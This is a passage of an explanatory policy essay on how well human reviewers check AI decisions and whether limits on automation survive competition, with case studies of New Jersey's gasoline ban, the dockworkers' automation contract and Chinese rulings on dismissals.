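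People also often rely on AI too little. Researchers at the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy found that people checking facts with an AI tool underused it, mainly because they overestimated their own knowledge. *Transparent systems, opaque results* reports that people rely more on automation as it gets more reliable, but still less than they should. So telling reviewers to be more skeptical would prevent some errors and cause others.

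Reviewers may also lose their skills, as the fractions experiment suggested. In randomized trials with 1,222 people, Dumbalska, Bakker and Dubey (2026) found that AI help also made people less persistent. MIT News' *Consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* reports a study in which people who had used AI to verify facts became 15% worse at spotting fake news without it.

### Whether the combination beats the machine

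Even a reviewer who catches some errors can lower overall accuracy by rejecting good advice. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of more than 100 experiments. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely scores vary) better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

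The result depended on whether people or the AI were better to begin with. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that the combination beat people alone by 0.46 when they were better than the AI, but did 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (October 2026), an update by the same research group, finds much the same pattern. People with AI now do 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, based on 1,955 results, and 0.35 worse than whichever does better alone, the person or the AI. If scores follow a bell curve, only about 36% of combinations would beat the average score of the better one alone. The margins of error overlap with those from 2024, so the shortfall hasn't clearly grown.

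The results behind these averages vary widely between tasks, and only 171 of the 1,955 include a test of the AI working alone. A benefits office would need such a test before deciding whether its reviewers improve the system's decisions. The experiments also require tasks with answers that researchers can score, whereas a caseworker sometimes has to decide whether to be lenient.

### Blame without control

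A reviewer who can't reliably catch errors may still take the blame for them. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares people in this position to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In EPIC's account of the comparison, a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest person.

Software flies a modern airliner for most of the trip, but American rules make the pilots legally responsible throughout, according to Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016). Green describes how Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a facial recognition match. The companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the investigators, who had been careless. But the chief had chosen to keep using the system, and he himself said it was wrong 96% of the time.

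Fear of blame can also make reviewers more deferential. A caseworker who accepts a wrong recommendation can say she followed the system, but if she rejects a correct one, she takes the blame alone. Making her feel more responsible may not solve this. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a hiring experiment in which reminding people that the final decision was theirs didn't help.

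Giving reviewers complete immunity would remove one reason for them to look carefully. It would be fairer to hold everyone involved responsible for what they control. A caseworker would answer for ignoring a letter she had time to read, her managers for giving her two minutes per claim, and the supplier for a system that misreads letters.

### Conditions that help

Human review is easier to defend when the office sets it up well, and the best-supported change is to have people decide before they see the advice. Agudo and colleagues asked 150 Spanish adults to judge three criminal cases from witness testimony, with help from a fictitious AI system that was right about the first two cases and wrong about the third. Half of them saw its assessment before judging and half afterward. In this experiment and a second one, wrong advice harmed people's judgments more when they saw it before judging.

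Agudo and colleagues also describe two earlier experiments with similar results. In one, people who predicted whether defendants would miss court or face another arrest were most accurate if they made their own estimate before seeing the algorithm's. In the other, about the carbohydrates in food, people who answered first followed wrong advice less often, though they still followed some of it. The participants in Agudo's first experiment were not officials, and deciding first loses some of the time AI saves. But it also gives the office a record of each caseworker's own judgment, which override rates don't provide.

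Expertise helps reviewers avoid errors. When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists in the mammogram study judged correctly 26 percentage points more often than the least experienced, and the cadets' error rate was less than half the public's. An office that replaces experienced caseworkers with cheaper staff to approve the system's decisions would lose much of this benefit.

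A reviewer who has independent evidence can compare it with the recommendation. In the hiring experiment that BrainFacts describes, people did better when shown a candidate's ratings on several factors than when shown a single overall score. Explanations from the system are less useful. Green cites studies in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, and Spatola notes that explanations help mainly when checking them is easier than doing the whole task.

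Warnings may help as well. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, found in three experiments on medical decisions that telling people about this risk made them less likely to adopt the AI's bias. But Green cites research showing that training can reduce automation bias, not eliminate it.

The case for more time and no quotas relies more on common sense. Even a skilled caseworker can't read a 40-page file in two minutes. But *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, notes that earlier findings are mixed on whether time pressure increases automation bias, and that the effect may depend on the task. An Eticas report in the AI Incident Database says Spanish officers raise VioGén's scores less often when they feel overworked, though its sample wasn't representative. Spatola also argues that productivity targets push people to accept what the system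 offers.

### When the system is more accurate than the reviewer

Suppose a system decides 95% of claims correctly and a caseworker 90%, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 1,000 claims, they will disagree about 140. The system will be right about 95 of those and the caseworker about 45. If she overrules it every time they disagree, accuracy falls to 90%, so she would do better to accept all of its decisions.

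But she may sometimes have information that the system lacks. Suppose that in 40 of the 140 disagreements she has spoken to the claimant, and that she is right in 30 of them. If she overrules the system only in those 40, she corrects 30 decisions and introduces 10 errors, and accuracy rises to 97%. A less accurate reviewer can therefore improve on a more accurate system if she has separate information and knows when to rely on it.

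Better systems also make checking less rewarding. In the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon argue that keeping people vigilant costs more as errors become rarer. If checking a claim takes $5 of a caseworker's time and 5% of decisions are wrong, finding each error costs at least $100. If 0.5% are wrong, it costs at least $1,000. They suggest having people judge when to trust the system instead of checking every decision.

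For decisions that mostly follow clear rules, such as calculating a payment, Green would let a trustworthy algorithm do most of the work. He warns that too much human involvement in these decisions could make the results worse. Where a decision requires discretion, he would keep people in charge even if the algorithm is good. An accurate algorithm can't settle whether a father who missed an appointment deserves another chance, because there may be no correct answer to predict.

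Someone also has to notice if the system gets worse. An office that decides 10,000 claims a month could have caseworkers decide a random 200 of them without seeing the system's answer. If the error rate rose from 1% to 5%, the expected number of errors in the sample would rise from 2 to 10. But if a fault affected only 20 claimants, there would be about a two-in-three chance that the sample included none of them. Those claimants would need a way to appeal to a person with the time and authority to review their case from scratch.

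Checking a sample and hearing appeals might catch most of the important errors with far fewer caseworkers, but a smaller staff would have less power to resist a bad order.

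## What limits cost and whether they survive competition

An office that keeps enough caseworkers to check samples, hear appeals and resist bad orders costs more to run than a fully automated one. Opponents of deployment limits argue that firms and countries that accept such costs will fall behind those that don't, and will then have to drop the limits.

Kulveit and colleagues accept much of this. Every limit means giving up something valuable, and the more valuable that is, the more a company can gain by getting around the limit. If only some countries adopt limits, the world's most powerful economies may be the ones whose people have the least influence. They therefore expect limits to serve "mostly as stopgaps" that gain time for something more robust.

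The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is more pessimistic in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. He calls stopping deployment "a way harder problem" than pausing development, because it means keeping every nation, firm and individual from using something that would help them compete. Where the law bars AI systems from acting alone, he expects many people to agree to act for them and do as they say. He also argues that human overseers won't help much if they don't understand the decisions and they know they will lose their jobs for slowing things down.

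Deployment limits can be worth having even if only one country adopts them. If a country automates its courts, defendants next door still get human judges, as long as their own country can afford to keep them. A pause on AI development is harder to keep within borders, because if one developer ignores it and releases its model, people everywhere can use it.

### The arithmetic of falling behind

Suppose two countries have economies of the same size. One limits AI and grows at 2% a year, while its rival grows at 3%. After 20 years, the first economy is 1.02²⁰ = 1.49 times its original size and the rival's is 1.03²⁰ = 1.81 times, so the first is about 18% smaller than the rival's. If AI lets the rival grow at 7%, the rival's economy reaches 3.87 times its original size, and the first is about 62% smaller.

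In both cases the country with limits is still 49% richer after 20 years. The danger comes from what the rival can do with its extra wealth. If the rival grows at 7% a year and spends 2% of its GDP on its military, the slower country would by then have to spend 5.2% of its own GDP to match it. Against a rival growing at 3%, it would need to spend only 2.4%.

These figures are for limits that slow the whole economy every year. A limit that covers only some work costs less. Suppose 10% of the economy is reserved work that never becomes more productive, while the other 90% grows at 7% a year. After 20 years, the economy is about 7% smaller than that of a rival growing at 7% throughout, measured at the original prices. If 40% is reserved, the share of jobs Bill Gates mentioned as an extreme, it is about 30% smaller. But this calculation leaves out any drag that reserved work puts on the rest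 of the economy. Reserving nursing probably wouldn't slow a chip factory much, but reserving engineering would.

Countries can also sustain a lower level of output for a long time. Germans work about a quarter fewer hours a year than Americans and produce less as a result, yet decades of trade haven't forced them to match American hours. The competition objection is therefore much stronger against limits that slow growth every year than against limits that lower output by a fixed amount.

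### Bans on self-service gasoline

New Jersey has banned drivers from pumping their own gasoline since 1949, and Oregon did so from 1951 until 2023. The bans reserve for paid staff a task that customers can easily do themselves. *The Impact Of Self-Service Bans In The Retail Gasoline Market* (Johnson and Romeo, 2000) reports that 23 states had such bans in 1968. By 1992 only New Jersey and Oregon still had them, and close to 80% of gasoline sales nationwide were self-service.

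Johnson and Romeo estimated that the two remaining bans raised stations' margins by 3 to 5 cents a gallon. The Oregon Office of Economic Analysis's *Self Service Gas and Taxes* (2012) reached the same range by comparing Oregon with Washington State. Oregon provided a better test in January 2018, when it allowed self-service in counties with fewer than 40,000 people. Vitor Melo compared daily prices in those counties with prices in larger ones, before and after the change. In a brief for the Cato Institute, he reports that the change lowered prices by an average of 4.4 cents a gallon, worth about $90 a year to a household with three drivers. The Knee Regulatory Research Center's *The Odd Staying Power of NJ Filling Station Attendants* (2026) says Oregon's data showed no clear change in prices, though other price movements may have hidden one.

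New Jersey has about 7,000 attendants, according to the Knee center, and roughly 6 million licensed drivers. If each driver buys 656 gallons a year, the national average in Melo's brief, an extra 4.4 cents a gallon costs them $173 million, or about $25,000 per attendant. Melo expects a larger effect in New Jersey because labor costs more there. A former head of the state's station owners' association predicted a saving of 15 cents a gallon, which would put the cost at about $84,000 per attendant.

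Some of those attendants would keep their jobs without the ban. Basker, Foster and Klimek (2017), in *Customer-Employee Substitution*, found that self-service stations employed about a quarter fewer attendants per pump than full-service ones. If the ban saves only a quarter of New Jersey's 7,000 jobs, even the 4.4-cent estimate implies a cost of about $99,000 a year for each job saved. In return, drivers can stay in their cars, which matters most to people who are old or disabled. Johnson and Romeo found that the bans gave little protection to small stations, which supporters had also hoped to protect.

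Oregon gave up its ban on self-service gasoline mainly because stations couldn't find enough attendants, not because drivers were buying gasoline elsewhere. Selsky (2023), in *‘It’s about time’*, quotes a man from a small town who told legislators that even top pay, insurance and retirement benefits didn't attract enough staff. A station owner said attendants couldn't stay outside for long in wildfire smoke and summer heat. Before the repeal, legislators had already allowed self-service at night in rural counties, then at all hours in eastern Oregon, and the fire marshal had suspended the ban during heat waves.

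Oregon's 2023 law still reserves some of the work for attendants. A station can't have more self-service pumps than staffed ones, and it has to charge the same price at both. OPB (2023) reports that opponents didn't expect anyone to enforce the rule and feared stations would stop employing attendants altogether. Fuel companies said they wouldn't lay anyone off because they were already short of staff, according to The Chronicle's *Self-serve gasoline is now legal across Oregon*.

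### The dockworkers' contract

Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf Coasts have limited automation through a contract. The *Master Contract*, which their union, the International Longshoremen's Association, and the port employers' alliance, USMX, signed in March 2025, runs until September 2030. It bars fully automated terminals and container-handling equipment, defining "fully automated" as "devoid of human interaction". It also bars remotely operated ship-to-shore cranes, which lift containers on and off ships.

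Employers can use remotely operated cranes to stack containers in the yard. When a crane handles cargo for ships or trucks, a union member has to control its movements, with help from cameras, sensors and systems that stop the load swinging. When a terminal is serving ships and trucks at the same time, each crane needs at least one operator. Fortune (2025) says the union contract gives ports more room to modernize but requires them to hire new workers if they do.

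An employer who wants to introduce other new technology must notify the union before buying it and negotiate staffing levels. If the two sides can't agree within 120 days, the dispute goes to a joint committee and then to an arbitrator, so the union can delay a machine but can't always block it. The union can also demand an independent audit. A terminal that breaks the rules must pay $10,000 a day, and if it refuses to acknowledge the violation, the union can withhold labor.

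The union won these terms after a three-day strike in October 2024 that shut down container shipping. Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* puts the pay rise at 62% over six years. FreightWaves reports that an earlier round of talks produced a ban on fully automated equipment, so the limit has survived at least one renewal.

It is unclear whether automation makes ports more competitive, although port operators and shipping companies say American ports are falling behind Rotterdam, Dubai and Singapore. Hansa's *Case for port automation not entirely convincing* (2021) describes a report by the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body, which found that automated ports were generally no more productive than conventional ones. In a 2017 McKinsey survey, people in the industry thought automated ports were safer and more predictable but generally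 less productive. The return on investment at some automated ports was up to one percentage point below the usual rate of about 8%.

Studies of automation at the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach disagree in line with their sponsors' interests. According to APM Research Lab, a report for the employers found large gains from automation. In response, a union-funded study attributed the automated terminals' extra cargo to expansion and business taken from other terminals. It also concluded that automation had eliminated nearly 5% of about 13,000 jobs (SupplyChainBrain), or roughly 650. *Port Infrastructure* (2024), by the congressional watchdog GAO, found mixed effects and too little research to draw broad conclusions. Some terminal operators told GAO that automated equipment stacked containers more densely, while others said it moved them more slowly.

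Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Container Terminal Automation* is more favorable to automation. It says early adopters underestimated some benefits, including faster truck turnaround and almost no disruption by labor. Fewer strikes give an operator a reason to automate even if the cranes are no faster, but dockworkers would lose the leverage that won them the contract. The evidence suggests that the bans have reduced ports' productivity only slightly so far, but most of that evidence comes from older machines, and better AI could make the same bans much more expensive.

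The contract also shows employers and workers adjusting a limit in response to competition. Since 1960, employers have paid royalties on containers that union members don't pack or unpack, and much of that money goes to dockworkers as extra pay. By the 2010s these and related charges came to $5.10 per ton of cargo. In 2015 the two sides kept the rest of their agreement but cut the charges to 55 cents for Caribbean trade through several southern ports, because competition was strongest there and the full rate put carriers that used union labor at a disadvantage.

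### Chinese rulings on workers replaced by AI

Chinese tribunals have limited automation indirectly, through dismissal law. In December 2025 Beijing's labor authorities published the case of a man surnamed Liu, who had collected map data by hand for a technology company since 2009. The company automated this work with AI, closed his department and dismissed him. It relied on Article 40 of the Labor Contract Law, which lets an employer end a contract if a major change in objective circumstances makes it impossible to carry out. The arbitrators ruled the dismissal unlawful because the company had chosen to adopt AI and couldn't pass the risks of that choice on to its employee.

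The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court ruled similarly in a case that became public in April 2026. An AI system had taken over the work of a quality supervisor surnamed Zhou. His employer offered him a lower position at 15,000 yuan a month, down from 25,000, and dismissed him when he refused. The court held that replacing him with AI was not a lawful ground for dismissal and that the offer was not a reasonable alternative.

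Under Chinese law, a worker whose employer dismisses him unlawfully can ask for his job back if the contract can still be carried out. Otherwise he gets twice the normal severance, which is generally one month's pay for each year of service. Someone who had earned 20,000 yuan a month for ten years would get 400,000 yuan instead of 200,000. If an AI system saved his employer 15,000 yuan a month, the employer would recover the 400,000 in about 27 months. So when workers take the money instead of the job, the rule works more like a tax on replacing them than a ban.

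The law also permits large layoffs more readily than individual dismissals. Article 41 lets an employer dismiss 20 or more people, or a tenth of its staff, after a major technological innovation if it still has too many workers after changing their contracts. The employer has to consult its staff and report its plan to the authorities. A company might therefore be able to replace a whole department with AI even if it can't lawfully replace one map-data collector.

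### What makes a limit last

Competition is weakest where the work has to be done in a particular place. New Jersey drivers can't buy a gas station attendant's services from abroad. They could fill up in Pennsylvania, but gasoline has been cheaper in New Jersey than in neighboring states, so drivers have tended to cross into New Jersey instead. A port is harder to move than a factory, though importers can sometimes use a different port. A company that writes software or does accounts for customers abroad has much less protection from competition.

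A limit is also more likely to survive if outsiders can see when someone breaks it. Anyone who drives into a gas station can see whether drivers are pumping their own gasoline. Basker and colleagues report that between 1977 and 1992, fewer than 5% of pumps were self-service in places that banned it, compared with 70% elsewhere. Some of the self-service pumps in places with bans may have been legal exceptions or reporting errors.

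Limits also need defenders who would notice their repeal. The dockworkers can stop a port, and public unions defend New York's LOADinG Act. New Jersey's ban on self-service gas has many supporters among drivers, and Governor Phil Murphy said in 2019 that trying to reverse it would be "political suicide" (The Conversation, *Why Jersey girls and guys still don't pump their own gas*). Melo estimates that the ban costs each driver only about $29 a year, which is probably too little to make many people campaign against it.

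A limit is easier to keep if competitors face the same rule. The dockworkers' contract covers ports from Maine to Texas, so a terminal in Savannah can't take business from one in New York by automating fully. ITIF's *Self-Service Gas as an International Development Indicator?* (2019) finds that nearly all the countries it identified as banning self-service gas are developing ones. ITIF considers the bans inefficient. They cost less where wages are low, so a shared rule may become harder to keep as countries get richer.

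| Limit | Must the work be local? | Can others see a breach? | Who defends it? | Who faces the same rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey's gasoline ban | Yes | Yes | Attendants and many drivers | All stations in the state |
| The dockworkers' contract | Mostly | Yes | A union that can strike | Employers from Maine to Texas |
| Chinese dismissal rulings | Depends on the job | Only if the reason for dismissal comes out | Dismissed workers, one case at a time | Employers across China |

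### How a limit erodes

A limit can remain in force while protecting fewer and fewer people, for example because organizations rename the tasks it covers. A benefits office that is barred from letting AI "decide" claims could let it "pre-sort" them into likely approvals and refusals for officials to confirm. The dockworkers' contract addresses this for clerical work such as timekeeping, which belongs to the union even when a computer does it.

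Employers can also keep a person in the job but leave her nothing to do. A port could put one operator in front of 20 cranes that stack containers by themselves. A law that required only "human involvement" would allow this. The rules on operators are meant to prevent it by requiring the operator to control the movement of cargo, not just watch it.

Outsourcing moves the work to a company that the rule doesn't cover. Port employers could have done this by selling the trailers that carry containers and letting the buyer hire other mechanics. The contract therefore requires buyers to keep using union mechanics until September 2030 and to impose the same condition if they resell. An office can also pass work to its customers. Gasoline stations cut attendants without using robots by having drivers pump their own gas. A benefits office could have claimants scan and check their own documents with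 an AI assistant.

New firms are the hardest to deal with. A startup that has never employed an accountant dismisses nobody when it uses AI to keep its books, so the Chinese rulings don't affect it. If it can charge half as much as an older firm, it may take that firm's customers, and the firm's accountants then lose their jobs because sales fall. A rule that protects workers only from their own employer can even help the startup by raising its established rivals' costs. To avoid this, a legislature would have to regulate the task, whoever performs it.

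### Border charges and treaties

A country needs other remedies for competition from abroad, such as a charge on imports. If limiting automation in its furniture factories raises the cost of making a chair from $100 to $108, it could charge importers $8 for each chair that a robot made abroad. The EU has a similar policy for carbon, which makes importers of steel, cement and some other goods pay for the emissions from producing them.

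A border charge would protect the country's furniture makers at home but not abroad, where their chairs would still cost $8 more. The government could refund the $8 on exports, but taxpayers would bear the cost. The government would also struggle to tell which imports to charge. A finished chair doesn't show whether a person or a robot sanded it, and a foreign factory may not open its records. If the country charged every imported chair, handmade ones would cost more too, and its trading partners might retaliate. Digital services would be even harder to charge, because a company can receive its accounts from abroad by email.

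A country can regulate services based on where people use the result instead of where the work takes place. The EU's AI Act already covers some foreign companies if people use their systems' output in the EU. A country could similarly require a human doctor to approve any diagnosis for a patient living there, even if the clinic is abroad. It could enforce this against a large clinic that wants to keep its patients, but probably not against an anonymous website.

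A treaty could hold competing countries to the same limits. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricted trade in them with countries that stayed out. This gave those countries a reason to join, and eventually all of them did. But the Protocol became easier to keep as industry found affordable substitutes, whereas the benefit of breaking an AI treaty would grow as the machines improved.

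Trade penalties might be too weak to stop countries from leaving a treaty. Suppose a country could raise its growth from 2% to 7% by leaving. After one year, its economy would be 4.9% larger than if it had stayed. If its exports were worth 20% of GDP and the remaining members put an 8% charge on all of them, the charge would cost it at most 1.6% of GDP. If leaving raised its growth only from 2% to 3%, the gain in the first year would be about 1%, and the same charge could outweigh it. But the gain would build up each year, and by the second year it might already exceed the charge.

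Members that controlled the supply of advanced chips could threaten a harsher penalty by refusing to sell any to a country that left the treaty. That threat would work only while those members stayed in the treaty and the country couldn't make its own chips. Narrow agreements, such as one on nuclear launches, are easier to sustain than a treaty that reserved 40% of jobs for people, because the jobs treaty would give every member a strong reason to cheat.
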